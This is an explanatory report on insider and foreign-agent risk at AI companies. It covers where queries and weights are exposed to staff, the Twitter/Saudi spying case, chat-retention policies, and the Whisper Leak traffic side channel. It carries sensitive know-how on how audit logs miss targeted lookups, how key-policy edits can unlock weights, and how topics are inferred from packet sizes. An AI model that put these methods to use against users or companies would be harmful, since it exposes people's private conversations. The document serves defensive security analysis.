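# Insider access and foreign-agent risk at frontier AI companies

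## What an insider at an AI company can reach

Insider risk at an AI company is the possibility that someone the company has given access to its systems, offices or information will use that access against the company or its users. The insider may be an employee, a contractor or someone who works for a supplier. Calling someone an insider does not imply wrongdoing, although usage varies. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, uses the term only for people who betray trust, while the British government's authority on the subject has since 2023 applied it to everyone with authorised access. A foreign agent is a person who acts for a foreign government, knowingly or under pressure, whether or not they have ever been charged.

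AI companies have begun hiring to counter this risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Security assessments reportedly put both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, below the third of five protection levels defined by the research institute RAND (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

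How much an insider could do depends on their role. Following a single message through the system is the easiest way to see this.

### The path of a query

A query is whatever a user or program sends to a model, including attached files and earlier turns of the conversation. If a lawyer at a shipyard pastes a draft naval contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the query includes both the contract and the request.

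The contract is plain text on the lawyer's laptop, where malware or the shipyard's IT administrators could read or change it. The AI company's staff have no direct access at this point, though they write the app the lawyer is typing into.

The app or browser then encrypts the query and sends it across the internet. An internet provider, or an intelligence service tapping the cable, can see the size and timing of the encrypted data but can't read it. If either altered the contract in transit, the connection would fail.

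A user's query is decrypted again when it reaches the AI company. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* names two places where software must work on the readable text. The paper outlines a research design and is not a full account of what the company runs. One of the two places is the API server, which receives the query, cuts it into tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and runs most of the surrounding logic. An engineer who administers this server, or who can ship code to it, could in principle copy or alter queries. Before the model runs, software also places the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, ahead of the lawyer's words. The lawyer normally doesn't see those instructions and so would not notice if someone had changed them.

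Large providers also run safety filters, often smaller models that score queries and answers for signs of abuse. These filters need access to the text they score, so they add another point at which the contract is exposed. Staff who set a filter's rules decide what it blocks and what it sends to a human reviewer. A dishonest employee in that role could exempt a chosen account, or flag a chosen person's conversations so that a colleague has a reason to open them.

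The second of Anthropic's two places is the inference server, where the model runs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the Pattern Labs and Anthropic white paper behind that outline, explains why data has to be decrypted here too. A model produces its answer by multiplying numbers that represent the query by its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the hardware needs the actual values of both. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical at the size and speed of large models. During the calculation, the contract, the answer and the weights are therefore all unencrypted on the same hardware. For this reason, *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for more private inference, treats everything that reaches an ordinary graphics processor as visible to the service provider.

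That hardware often belongs to a cloud company, which gives access to people the AI developer has never interviewed. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the privileged roles: support staff and those who run the host machines, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), the storage, the network and the data centre. The AI developer Cohere warns in its *Security Model* that without special protection, one highly privileged party on the path can read anything in the host's memory. A cloud's administrators and other tenants could also influence the model's results, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

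Confidential computing offers special protection for queries and weights. A chip seals off a region of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read, and issues a signed proof of which code is running inside. A separate key server checks the proof before releasing the key that decrypts the query or the weights. This would shut out many curious administrators. But when Anthropic described its design, not every AI chip fully supported the technique, and the company still relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. According to NVIDIA, sealed memory also gives no protection against a malicious software image supplied by the model provider, so an insider on the team that writes the sealed code is still a risk. The technique is not yet the normal way to serve a chatbot. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about 70% odds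 that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

The answer travels back to the lawyer by the same route, and the provider usually stores a copy of the exchange. An insider can then look for it later instead of having to intercept it as it happens. OpenAI tells its consumer users that authorised staff and outside service providers may open stored chats for several purposes. An administrator of the storage system might also be able to alter or delete them.

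### Queries, secrets and answers

An insider can reach what users ask, what the company knows, and what the model answers. Protecting one of these does little to protect the others. *SpliTEE* lists hiding the weights from users and hiding prompts from the provider as separate goals. Ordinary remote hosting hides the weights, since users receive only the model's output, but it does nothing to hide prompts from the provider.

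**The secrecy of queries** depends on many people. Infrastructure engineers need access to servers to repair them. Abuse reviewers need to read suspicious conversations, support staff need to see what went wrong for a customer, and contractors label samples for training. Few of these people need access to the weights. A foreign government that controlled one of them could search queries for an exile's plans, a company's negotiating position or officials' unfinished work. Many officials use AI regularly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a figure of 64% for US federal employees who use it daily or several times a week. Stolen queries can also be exposed to people other than the thief. *Confidential LLM Inference* gives the example of someone who takes health records from a cloud-hosted model and uses them to train another one. Strangers might then extract names and medical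 histories by asking the new model ordinary questions.

An insider may be able to breach **the secrecy of weights and algorithmic insights**. Researchers need access to the weights, or at least the ability to run experiments on them. Infrastructure engineers load the weights onto servers, and cloud staff maintain those servers. A government with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's knowledge, filters or account bans, and could retrain it for its own purposes.

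Algorithmic insights, the techniques behind the model, are harder to secure because they sit in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now sift through it. OpenAI replies that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. If so, the shared repository mainly exposed insights, which could still save a rival a good deal of research.

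**The integrity of outputs** means, roughly, that users get answers from the model the company intended to give them. Banerjee and Aarne define it as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, and argue that it has received much less attention than secrecy. Researchers who prepare the later stages of training need to change the model's behaviour, deployment engineers need to replace old versions with new ones, and outside firms supply training data. Any of these roles offers a way to tamper, and editing the system prompt doesn't even require retraining the model.

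Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about a swap, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a doctored copy trained elsewhere. The defence is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, for the approved weights and regularly compare it with the hash of the weights in service. This does not work during training, because the weights change constantly. While a stolen contract hurts the shipyard and its customer, a coding model that inserts vulnerabilities into the software it writes, or an analysis tool that understates an adversary's strength, could hurt everyone who relies on it.

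### Who the insider might be

Martin and Mercer draw on known cases to distinguish insiders by whether they act deliberately or unwittingly, whether they direct themselves or are recruited or coerced by an outside party, and whether they become hostile before or after joining. These differences matter because a measure that stops one kind of insider may be useless against another.

Martin and Mercer find that most known insiders turned after they joined, and they expect the greatest harm from people whom a capable outside organisation recruits and directs. A recruited employee typically joins honestly and only later develops a motive, whether money, ideology or a grievance, that a foreign service exploits. A background check at hiring would miss this because the motive does not yet exist.

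An applicant under a false identity is hostile from the start. Martin and Mercer say such infiltration is less common but known to happen. Checks on identity papers, degrees and former employers have a better chance of catching this kind of insider than any other.

A foreign government can coerce an unwilling employee by threatening their relatives or invoking a law that obliges its citizens to help its intelligence services. Having relatives abroad makes pressure possible but is not evidence that anyone has applied it. If a company treats every employee with relatives abroad as a suspect, those employees have good reason to keep quiet when they are threatened. A safe way to report threats is probably more useful here than another interview.

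A careless employee can help a foreign service without meaning to, by leaving an access token in a public file or telling a friendly stranger too much at a conference.

A company's systems treat an outsider with stolen credentials as an insider. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that researchers at the security startup Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account in the summer of 2026 and reached the company's internal code repository, where they stopped without reading the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a tricked employee, a compromised workstation, a leaked token and a recruited insider as routes to the same decryption rights.

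The most dangerous insider may be senior or junior. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers work directly on training data and weights and attract less notice. No one knows how many insiders of any sort are at work in AI companies. The capable ones hide, and Martin and Mercer caution that organisations tend to assume they have no insiders because they have found no evidence of any.

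### The basic controls

**Vetting** is the check on a person before the company grants access, such as a call to the university that supposedly awarded their degree. It is part of personnel security, which also includes monitoring during employment and removing access when someone leaves. Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer, a computer security researcher, acknowledge that many of the field's customs rest on little empirical evidence and that practitioners still lack reliable signs that a trusted colleague is about to betray the organization.

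**Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the access their current task requires. An abuse reviewer might see the conversation that a filter flagged but not the rest of the user's history. Over time, people accumulate access because they keep their old permissions when they change jobs, which security staff call privilege creep.

An account of what an insider can reach also has to include the right to change permissions, which is easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account at a developer that stores its encrypted weights with a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted file and the entry for its key, edits the policy on who may use that key, and decrypts the weights. The administrator had not been given permission to read the weights, but the power to edit the policy let the attacker grant that permission.

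**Compartments** divide information so that access to one project does not give access to another. A simple way to do this is to use separate code repositories. Folders within a shared repository don't serve the same purpose, at least on GitHub, where Plumb notes that app permissions apply to the whole repository and can't restrict reading by directory. Banerjee and Aarne consider splitting up the teams that filter training data so that no insider understands the entire process, but they concede that this would slow the work, might make the filters worse, and would concentrate power in the few people who still see everything.

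**Two-person approval** means that nobody can make a sensitive change alone. In Anthropic's design, the sealed part of the system accepts only programs signed by the company's build server, and the signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code. This is a strong defence against a lone saboteur, but it does very little against a lone spy because, as Plumb's account of GitHub shows, a required review limits what a person can merge into the code but not what they can see.

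**Audit logs** record who opened or changed something and when. They are the main defence against people who abuse access their job requires, but they are easy to overrate. If a reviewer opens 200 conversations in a day, 197 because a filter flagged them and three because a foreign handler asked for them, the log shows 200 similar entries. The misuse goes unnoticed until someone compares the log with the list of flagged conversations and asks about the three that don't match. At a large company, no one could do this by eye. Martin and Mercer say a human investigator can't digest access logs until they have been processed, and suggest that AI could pick out the odd patterns.

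The comparison also fails if the reviewer, or a friend who administers the log server, can delete entries. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend tamper-proof logs and, for training data, write-once storage, where a computer can add records but not change them. It makes sense for a team with no access to the conversations to keep the log. Even a perfect log reveals misuse only after the event, and it doesn't show whether someone who opened a document photographed the screen. For the weights of especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest going further and keeping the key service offline except when the inference system needs it, so that an insider can't request a key for much of the time.

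## Stored conversations: who can read what users ask

Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign agent used staff access to read AI users' queries. In the closest proven case, from 2014 and 2015, two employees of the social network Twitter, now X, looked up the private details of people who criticised the Saudi government. A jury convicted one, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. The other, Ali Alzabarah, fled to Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial, so most of what follows about him is allegation.

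### The Twitter employees

Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from November 2013 to May 2015. He helped public figures get the badge that confirmed an account as theirs, and he handled their complaints about impostors. For this work Twitter gave him Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed the email address, phone number and IP address behind a username. (An IP address identifies an internet connection and can help to locate the person using it.)

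The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) traces Abouammo's recruitment to June 2014, when he arranged for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs to tour Twitter's San Francisco office. One of them was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. Binasaker first made a routine request for a verification badge on the prince's account. When they met again in London that December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

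About a week later Abouammo looked up @mujtahidd in Profile Viewer, and did so on six more days over the next ten weeks. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Binasaker sent two more payments of $100,000 after Abouammo had left the company.

Abouammo and Binasaker used WhatsApp, and investigators did not recover the messages. The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he saw, but found a good deal of circumstantial evidence that he had. This kind of misuse is hard to spot. One of the records Abouammo opened was for a second account, @HSANATT, which Binasaker had complained about and Twitter suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. Dealing with impostors was part of Abouammo's job, so a colleague reading the log would have had no obvious reason to question the lookup.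 It looked like spying because of the emails, the watch and the bank transfers, none of which were in Twitter's log.

Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer who helped keep the service running. In a *Criminal Complaint* sworn in November 2019, FBI agent Letitia Wu alleges that he had no business reason to access individual users' accounts. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah might have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, which sounds like privilege creep. Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, acted as a go-between.

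On 14 May 2015 Alzabarah flew to Washington, where Binasaker was travelling with a Saudi delegation, and stayed less than 12 hours. He had not opened any user's private data since February. A week after the trip he started, and by 18 November he had opened the records of more than 6,000 users. He opened about 5,502 of them on a single day, 14 June, possibly with bulk searches. He carried on during a month's leave in Saudi Arabia.

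Saudi police had already asked Twitter about at least 33 of the usernames through emergency disclosure requests, which legally allow a company to hand over data when someone's life may be in danger. Wu's account of 6 June 2015 shows what an insider could add. Around midday in California, Alzabarah accessed four users' accounts within half an hour. Less than five hours later, Binasaker saved a note about the same four people in his email. It gave an IP address and last login for one man and placed another in Turkey. Twitter had granted Saudi requests for two of the four accounts and had no record of a request for the others. The login time in the note was later than Twitter's official reply about that user, so it can't have come from the reply. This is better evidence of a handover than anything prosecutors had against Abouammo, but no court has tested it.

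Twitter learned about Alzabarah from Western intelligence officials, who told its executives in late 2015 that the Saudis were grooming him, according to a New York Times report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis' Image Makers*. Twitter confronted him on 2 December. He admitted accessing accounts without permission and said he had been curious. The company put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him from the building. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and he resigned by email from the plane.

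Twitter's investigation found no evidence that the employee had given anything to the Saudis, according to Engadget's *Saudi Arabia groomed Twitter employee for spying* (2018). Twitter still sent safety alerts to dozens of the account holders he had looked up.

Twitter's logs were detailed enough for the FBI to reconstruct the engineer's lookups almost to the minute, yet nobody at the company seems to have acted on them for six months. He opened 5,502 user records in one day, so a simple alarm on the number of lookups would probably have caught him. The same alarm would have missed Abouammo, who opened a handful of records with a tool he was supposed to use.

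Wu says Twitter restricted access after December 2015 to staff whose duties required it. But Peiter Zatko, who led the company's security from 2020 to 2022, later made a whistleblower complaint. According to the trial judge's summary, he alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data, and that nobody logged what engineers did in the production environment. Both accounts could be true, since a company can restrict access to one viewing tool and leave the databases behind it open.

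In August 2022 the jury found Abouammo guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him on five other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000 for the watch and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. In December 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025.

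A year later, on 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's six convictions. When FBI agents visited his Seattle home in 2018, he had gone upstairs and forged an invoice to explain the Saudi money. The justices held that prosecutors should have tried him for this in Seattle, not San Francisco. The ruling left his foreign-agent and fraud convictions in place (Star-Telegram, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

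The effects of the lookups on the people concerned are harder to establish. In 2021, a Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, who had mocked the kingdom from an anonymous Twitter account, to 20 years in prison. How the government connected him to the account remains unknown, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023). Another dissident sued Twitter for negligence after Saudi moles allegedly got into his account. Mealey's *9th Circuit Denies Saudi Dissident Rehearing Over Hacked Twitter Account* (2024) reports that the courts dismissed those claims and that the appeals court refused to rehear them in December 2024. So users can't count on the threat of lawsuits to make a company watch its staff more closely.

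### What chatbot companies keep

Abouammo and Alzabarah mostly sought contact details that would identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Someone with the same access at a chatbot company might not need such details, because users often tell the chatbot who they are and what they are planning.

How much an insider could find depends first on how long the company keeps conversations. ChatGPT saves ordinary chats until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then removes them from the user's view immediately and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

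If the shipyard lawyer uploads a draft contract and ChatGPT saves it to the file library, the contract stays there even if the lawyer later deletes the chat. Archiving a chat doesn't change how long the company keeps it.

Anthropic's consumer terms of autumn 2025 let the company keep chats for up to five years if the user allows it to train on them. Otherwise it removes deleted chats from its back-end storage within 30 days. It can keep conversations that break its usage rules for longer. In 2025 Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users could shorten or lengthen that period. If human reviewers had looked at a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original.

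OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let some people read some conversations. People authorised by OpenAI may open consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user or fix a fault, handle a legal matter, or improve the models. Opting out of training prevents only the last of these uses. Anthropic's staff can't read chats by default, but its safety team can open them to enforce the usage rules, and users can share a conversation by sending feedback on it. Google's reviewers include employees of outside contractors, and Google warns Gemini users not to type anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

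OpenAI says that it monitors and logs all access to user content, and that staff must take security and privacy training before they see any. The Twitter case suggests that monitoring matters more than logging, because Twitter kept logs and both men had signed a promise to protect user data, but neither measure stopped them. Outsiders cannot check how well OpenAI monitors access. A contractor who labels conversations also has the same advantage Abouammo had, because the job requires opening strangers' records.

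OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, including through its API, which lets other firms' software use its models. Contracts govern that content. A guide from the privacy software company Usercentrics lists three grounds on which OpenAI staff may open conversations in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations: to resolve an incident, to recover a conversation with the user's explicit permission, or to comply with the law.

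These terms narrow access at OpenAI, but the customer has insiders too. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's terms, describes a May 2026 revision under which a customer's workspace administrators can view, export and delete any user's conversations. If the shipyard has such a workspace, a foreign service that wants the naval contract could recruit someone in the shipyard's IT department instead of someone at OpenAI. ConductAtlas also notes that OpenAI may now keep deleted conversations for more than 30 days if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

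### When people have opened the logs

In one case of human review, OpenAI employees read the ChatGPT conversations of a person who would carry out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Automated screening had flagged the account in June 2025. The conversations described gun violence, and employees debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

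The case matters for insider risk because a filter picked out one user's conversations, and several employees could then read and discuss them. Most of the public argument since then has been about whether the company should have called the police. Reviewing flagged conversations is part of a safety team's job, and after Tumbler Ridge there is good reason to want more of it, but each added reviewer is another person a foreign intelligence service could approach.

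In 2024, a suspected China-based group tried to get into OpenAI employees' accounts by posing as a ChatGPT user and sending them customer-support emails (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). The disguise was sensible because support workers have to open messages from strangers and may need to see a user's account to help. The attempt is not evidence that anyone read a user's query.

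The lack of a known case at an AI company is only weak evidence that none has happened. Twitter learned about Alzabarah from intelligence officials, and a newspaper made the case public almost three years later. A similar case that began at an AI company in 2025 could easily still be secret.

Courts can also order AI companies to keep users' chats and hand them over. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order that OpenAI give the plaintiffs about 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

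OpenAI first had to strip identifying details from the 20 million conversations, which helps but is difficult to do completely. Removing the lawyer's name from a chat doesn't hide the shipyard if the contract names the ship. The preservation order arguably mattered more for insider risk, because for several months an employee with access to the preserved chats could have found ones that users believed were gone. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access them.

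Governments also demand user data directly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish counts of these demands. The counts help measure official pressure, but they don't include insider theft. A full count of Saudi requests to Twitter would have included two of the four people in Binasaker's note, but not the other two, whose data Alzabarah allegedly supplied.

### Zero retention

The most direct way to protect users' conversations is not to store them. OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default and offers a zero-retention option, according to ConductAtlas. With zero retention, the server holds the text in memory while the model processes it, then discards it without saving a copy.

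Zero retention stops an insider from searching past conversations. An employee whom a foreign service recruits in June can't look up what an exile asked in March, and a court can't order the company to produce it. OpenAI told API customers with zero retention that the New York Times preservation order did not affect them.

An engineer who can change the server's code could still copy queries as they arrive. This is riskier than searching an archive, because the engineer has to choose a target in advance and leave a code change that a colleague might notice. The customer's software may keep its own copy, and the AI company still has billing records that show who used the model, when and how much. ConductAtlas advises customers to confirm that someone has switched the option on and to check whether deletion covers metadata and logs.

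Zero retention also makes security work harder, because a company that discards conversations has less evidence when it investigates an attack or tries to detect a rival copying its model through mass queries.

### Automated summaries

AI companies can learn what people use their models for without employees reading chats by having a model read them instead. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. A model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and the user's task. The system groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users, and a final automated check looks for anything that could identify a person. An analyst can then see that many people asked for help with contracts without seeing any user's contract.

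This is a real barrier for curious analysts, and it removes one common excuse for giving many staff access to raw chats. But the raw chats still exist, and the people who run the storage can still reach them. When Anthropic's safety staff use the system to look for abuse, they can also trace groups back to individual accounts, which they need to do to ban anyone.

Labels that describe a conversation can be sensitive even without its text. According to Usercentrics, OpenAI may run business customers' content through automated classifiers, which produce metadata that does not contain the original content. If a classifier marked a conversation as being about asylum law and the company stored that label with the account's name, a foreign agent with access to the labels could find the few hundred accounts worth opening without reading anything else. Grouped statistics are much safer than labels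 attached to accounts, although the same kind of software produces both.

### Confidential computing

Of the three measures, only confidential computing protects a query while the model is processing it. Anthropic and others have proposed this method, which runs the model in sealed memory. How much it narrows access depends on who checks the chip's signed proof of which code is running.

If the AI company checks the proof, users are protected from the cloud provider's administrators but still have to trust the AI company. In a stricter design, the lawyer's device checks the proof before it sends anything. It compares the code's fingerprint with a published list of approved versions, then encrypts the query with a key that only the sealed memory can use. The company's other servers pass along data they can't read. The code in the sealed memory runs the model and encrypts the reply before sending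 it out. A bribed administrator at either company would find only encrypted text.

Even then, the proof is still valid if an insider has written the approved version to log every query. Outside experts therefore need to be able to inspect the code, and the company needs to publish every version so that it can't give one targeted user a different one.

Chat history is another weak point, because the service has to save conversations so that users can reopen them. If the company controls the key that encrypts the history, the same administrators can read it. Keeping the key on the user's device avoids this, but a user who loses the device may lose the history too.

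Abuse review is harder to reconcile with sealed memory. A filter can run inside it and block requests, but the employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account could not have read its conversations unless the system had been designed to release flagged ones. A dishonest employee who sets the filter's rules could then write one that releases a chosen person's chats. A company could limit this risk by publishing the rules along with the code, but that would also help people who want to evade them.

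Sealed memory also does not protect against an eavesdropper on the network, who can sometimes infer the subject of a conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted messages.

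## Whisper Leak: inferring encrypted queries from network traffic

A government that eavesdrops on the network doesn't need to recruit anyone at the AI company to detect when users ask about a chosen topic. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise one such topic from the size and timing of encrypted packets. The software did better than chance on all 28 models tested, and nearly perfectly on many.

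### How an encrypted answer gives away its topic

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Under TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, each encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. If a model sends "The", " contract", " is" and " void" separately, an observer who subtracts the fixed amount can work out that the tokens are 3, 9, 3 and 5 characters long, counting the spaces. The observer also sees the pauses between packets, which vary because some tokens take longer to produce than others.

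In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used a language model to guess the words from a list of lengths like this one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, responded by adding a random amount of filler to each message. McDonald and Bar Or tried only to tell whether a conversation was on a given topic. Their method also worked on some services that send several tokens in one packet, where guessing individual words is much harder.

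The observer has to be on the network path between the user and the AI company. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, lists as examples a state operating at the internet provider level, someone on the local network, and someone on the same Wi-Fi router. If the shipyard lawyer works on the naval contract from a hotel abroad, the hotel, its internet provider and any government that can compel either of them could all watch the traffic. Microsoft suggests using a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company. This makes the traffic harder for the hotel to analyze, but the VPN company can then see what the hotel's provider saw before.

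### Training the classifier

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version to every model 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added extra spaces to the questions so that providers couldn't reuse stored answers, and recorded the packet sizes and the pauses between packets in the replies.

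The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on the labelled recordings and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out of training. Answers to the same question tend to produce similar network traffic, perhaps because many of them open with nearly the same sentence. The classifiers learn to recognize this similarity without access to the text of the conversation.

The 28 models came from 11 providers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each attack's score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score a little under 50% on this data. Attacks scored 97% or more against 17 models, 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, 82% to 84% against the Gemini models, and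 71% to 78% against Amazon's Nova models. Packet sizes revealed much more than timing. Against Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone.

These results cover a very narrow topic. The 100 versions are mostly ways of asking whether money laundering is illegal, and few of the Quora questions are close to that subject. Distinguishing naval contracts from other shipping contracts would be harder for a classifier. However, McDonald and Bar Or studied only single questions, and a long conversation might well reveal more.

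### When the topic is rare

Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. A government monitoring real traffic would find its topic far less often, so even a low rate of false alarms would matter a great deal.

Suppose a government monitors a million conversations, of which 100, or 1 in 10,000, are on the topic it is looking for. A classifier with 50% recall would flag 50 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 999,900, that would add about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 5% of the roughly 1,050 flagged conversations would be on that topic.

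The table gives the precision McDonald and Bar Or projected for six of the models, using the same mix of 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. It shows how the projected precision changes as the attacker tries to catch a larger share of the targets.

| Model and host | 5% caught | 10% caught | 20% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
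| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 100% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini (Microsoft) | 100% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 100% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Seventeen models had a projected precision of 100% at recalls up to 20%, and eight of them still did at 50%. These projections are far above the 5% in the example, but they rest on very few false alarms. The figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations. One false alarm in 2,340 is a rate of 0.043%, which at 50% recall gives a precision of 10.5%, exactly the figure for GPT-4.1-mini. So "100%" seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 unrelated conversations, and a single one would have lowered the projected precision to 10.5% or less.

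Zero false alarms in 2,340 unrelated conversations is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%. At that rate, if an attacker caught 20% of the targets, only about 1.5% of the conversations they flagged would be real targets. Microsoft warns that the volume and diversity of its data limit the projections. The researchers would have needed a much larger set of unrelated conversations to distinguish 100% precision from 5%.

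Even 5% could be useful, because it is nearly 500 times better than picking conversations at random. A security service could use the flagged list to decide whom to investigate by other means, and it would have more reason to trust the list if the same person appeared several times. The attack would probably also improve with more training data. In a larger collection of about 121,000 conversations with GPT-4o, the classifiers were still getting better as the researchers added data.

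When the research was published, there was no indication that anyone had used the technique in a real attack, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. This is only mildly reassuring, because an eavesdropper who only records packets leaves nothing in the AI company's logs.

### What the fixes left behind

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined to act or never replied.

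OpenAI's fix adds a string of random characters to each streamed message so that its length no longer matches the text. Microsoft adopted the same method, and Mistral adopted a similar one. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the padding is on by default and adds a small amount of data. Developers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth, so people using their apps may not know whether it is on.

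Padding lowered the classifier's score on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o-mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending responses from OpenAI's version in batches of five tokens had a similar effect, lowering the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, although batching worked much better on most of the other models tested. Batching also makes the text arrive in bursts. Mixing in fake packets lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Random delays are another option, but they slow the answer down, so McDonald and Bar Or tested fake packets, which keep the real text moving.

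Padding lowered the attack's score by only four or five points, but Microsoft says this was enough that it no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its Azure service. The table suggests how a small drop could be enough. In the first round of tests, before any fix, the attack scored 93% against Microsoft's GPT-4o-mini, about the same as it later scored with padding. In that first round, if an attacker had tried to catch half the targets, only 0.4% of the conversations they flagged would have been real targets. The comparison is rough, and a better classifier could offset some of the effect of padding.

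Padding doesn't hide timing either. Some services speed up their models by guessing several tokens ahead, so predictable passages arrive faster. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used these timing differences to tell specific messages apart on ChatGPT and Claude, according to the abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier reposted in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* in February 2026.

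A user's protection also depends on which app they use. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots batched and padded their answers, but many apps that other companies build on the same models did not. An app may receive a padded answer from OpenAI, strip out the padding and then stream the text to its user one token at a time. On a chatbot of this kind, a classifier identified the correct topic from a list of ten legal topics 89% of the time. The lawyer could therefore be safer pasting the contract into ChatGPT than into a specialist legal tool that runs on an OpenAI model, at least from this kind of eavesdropper.

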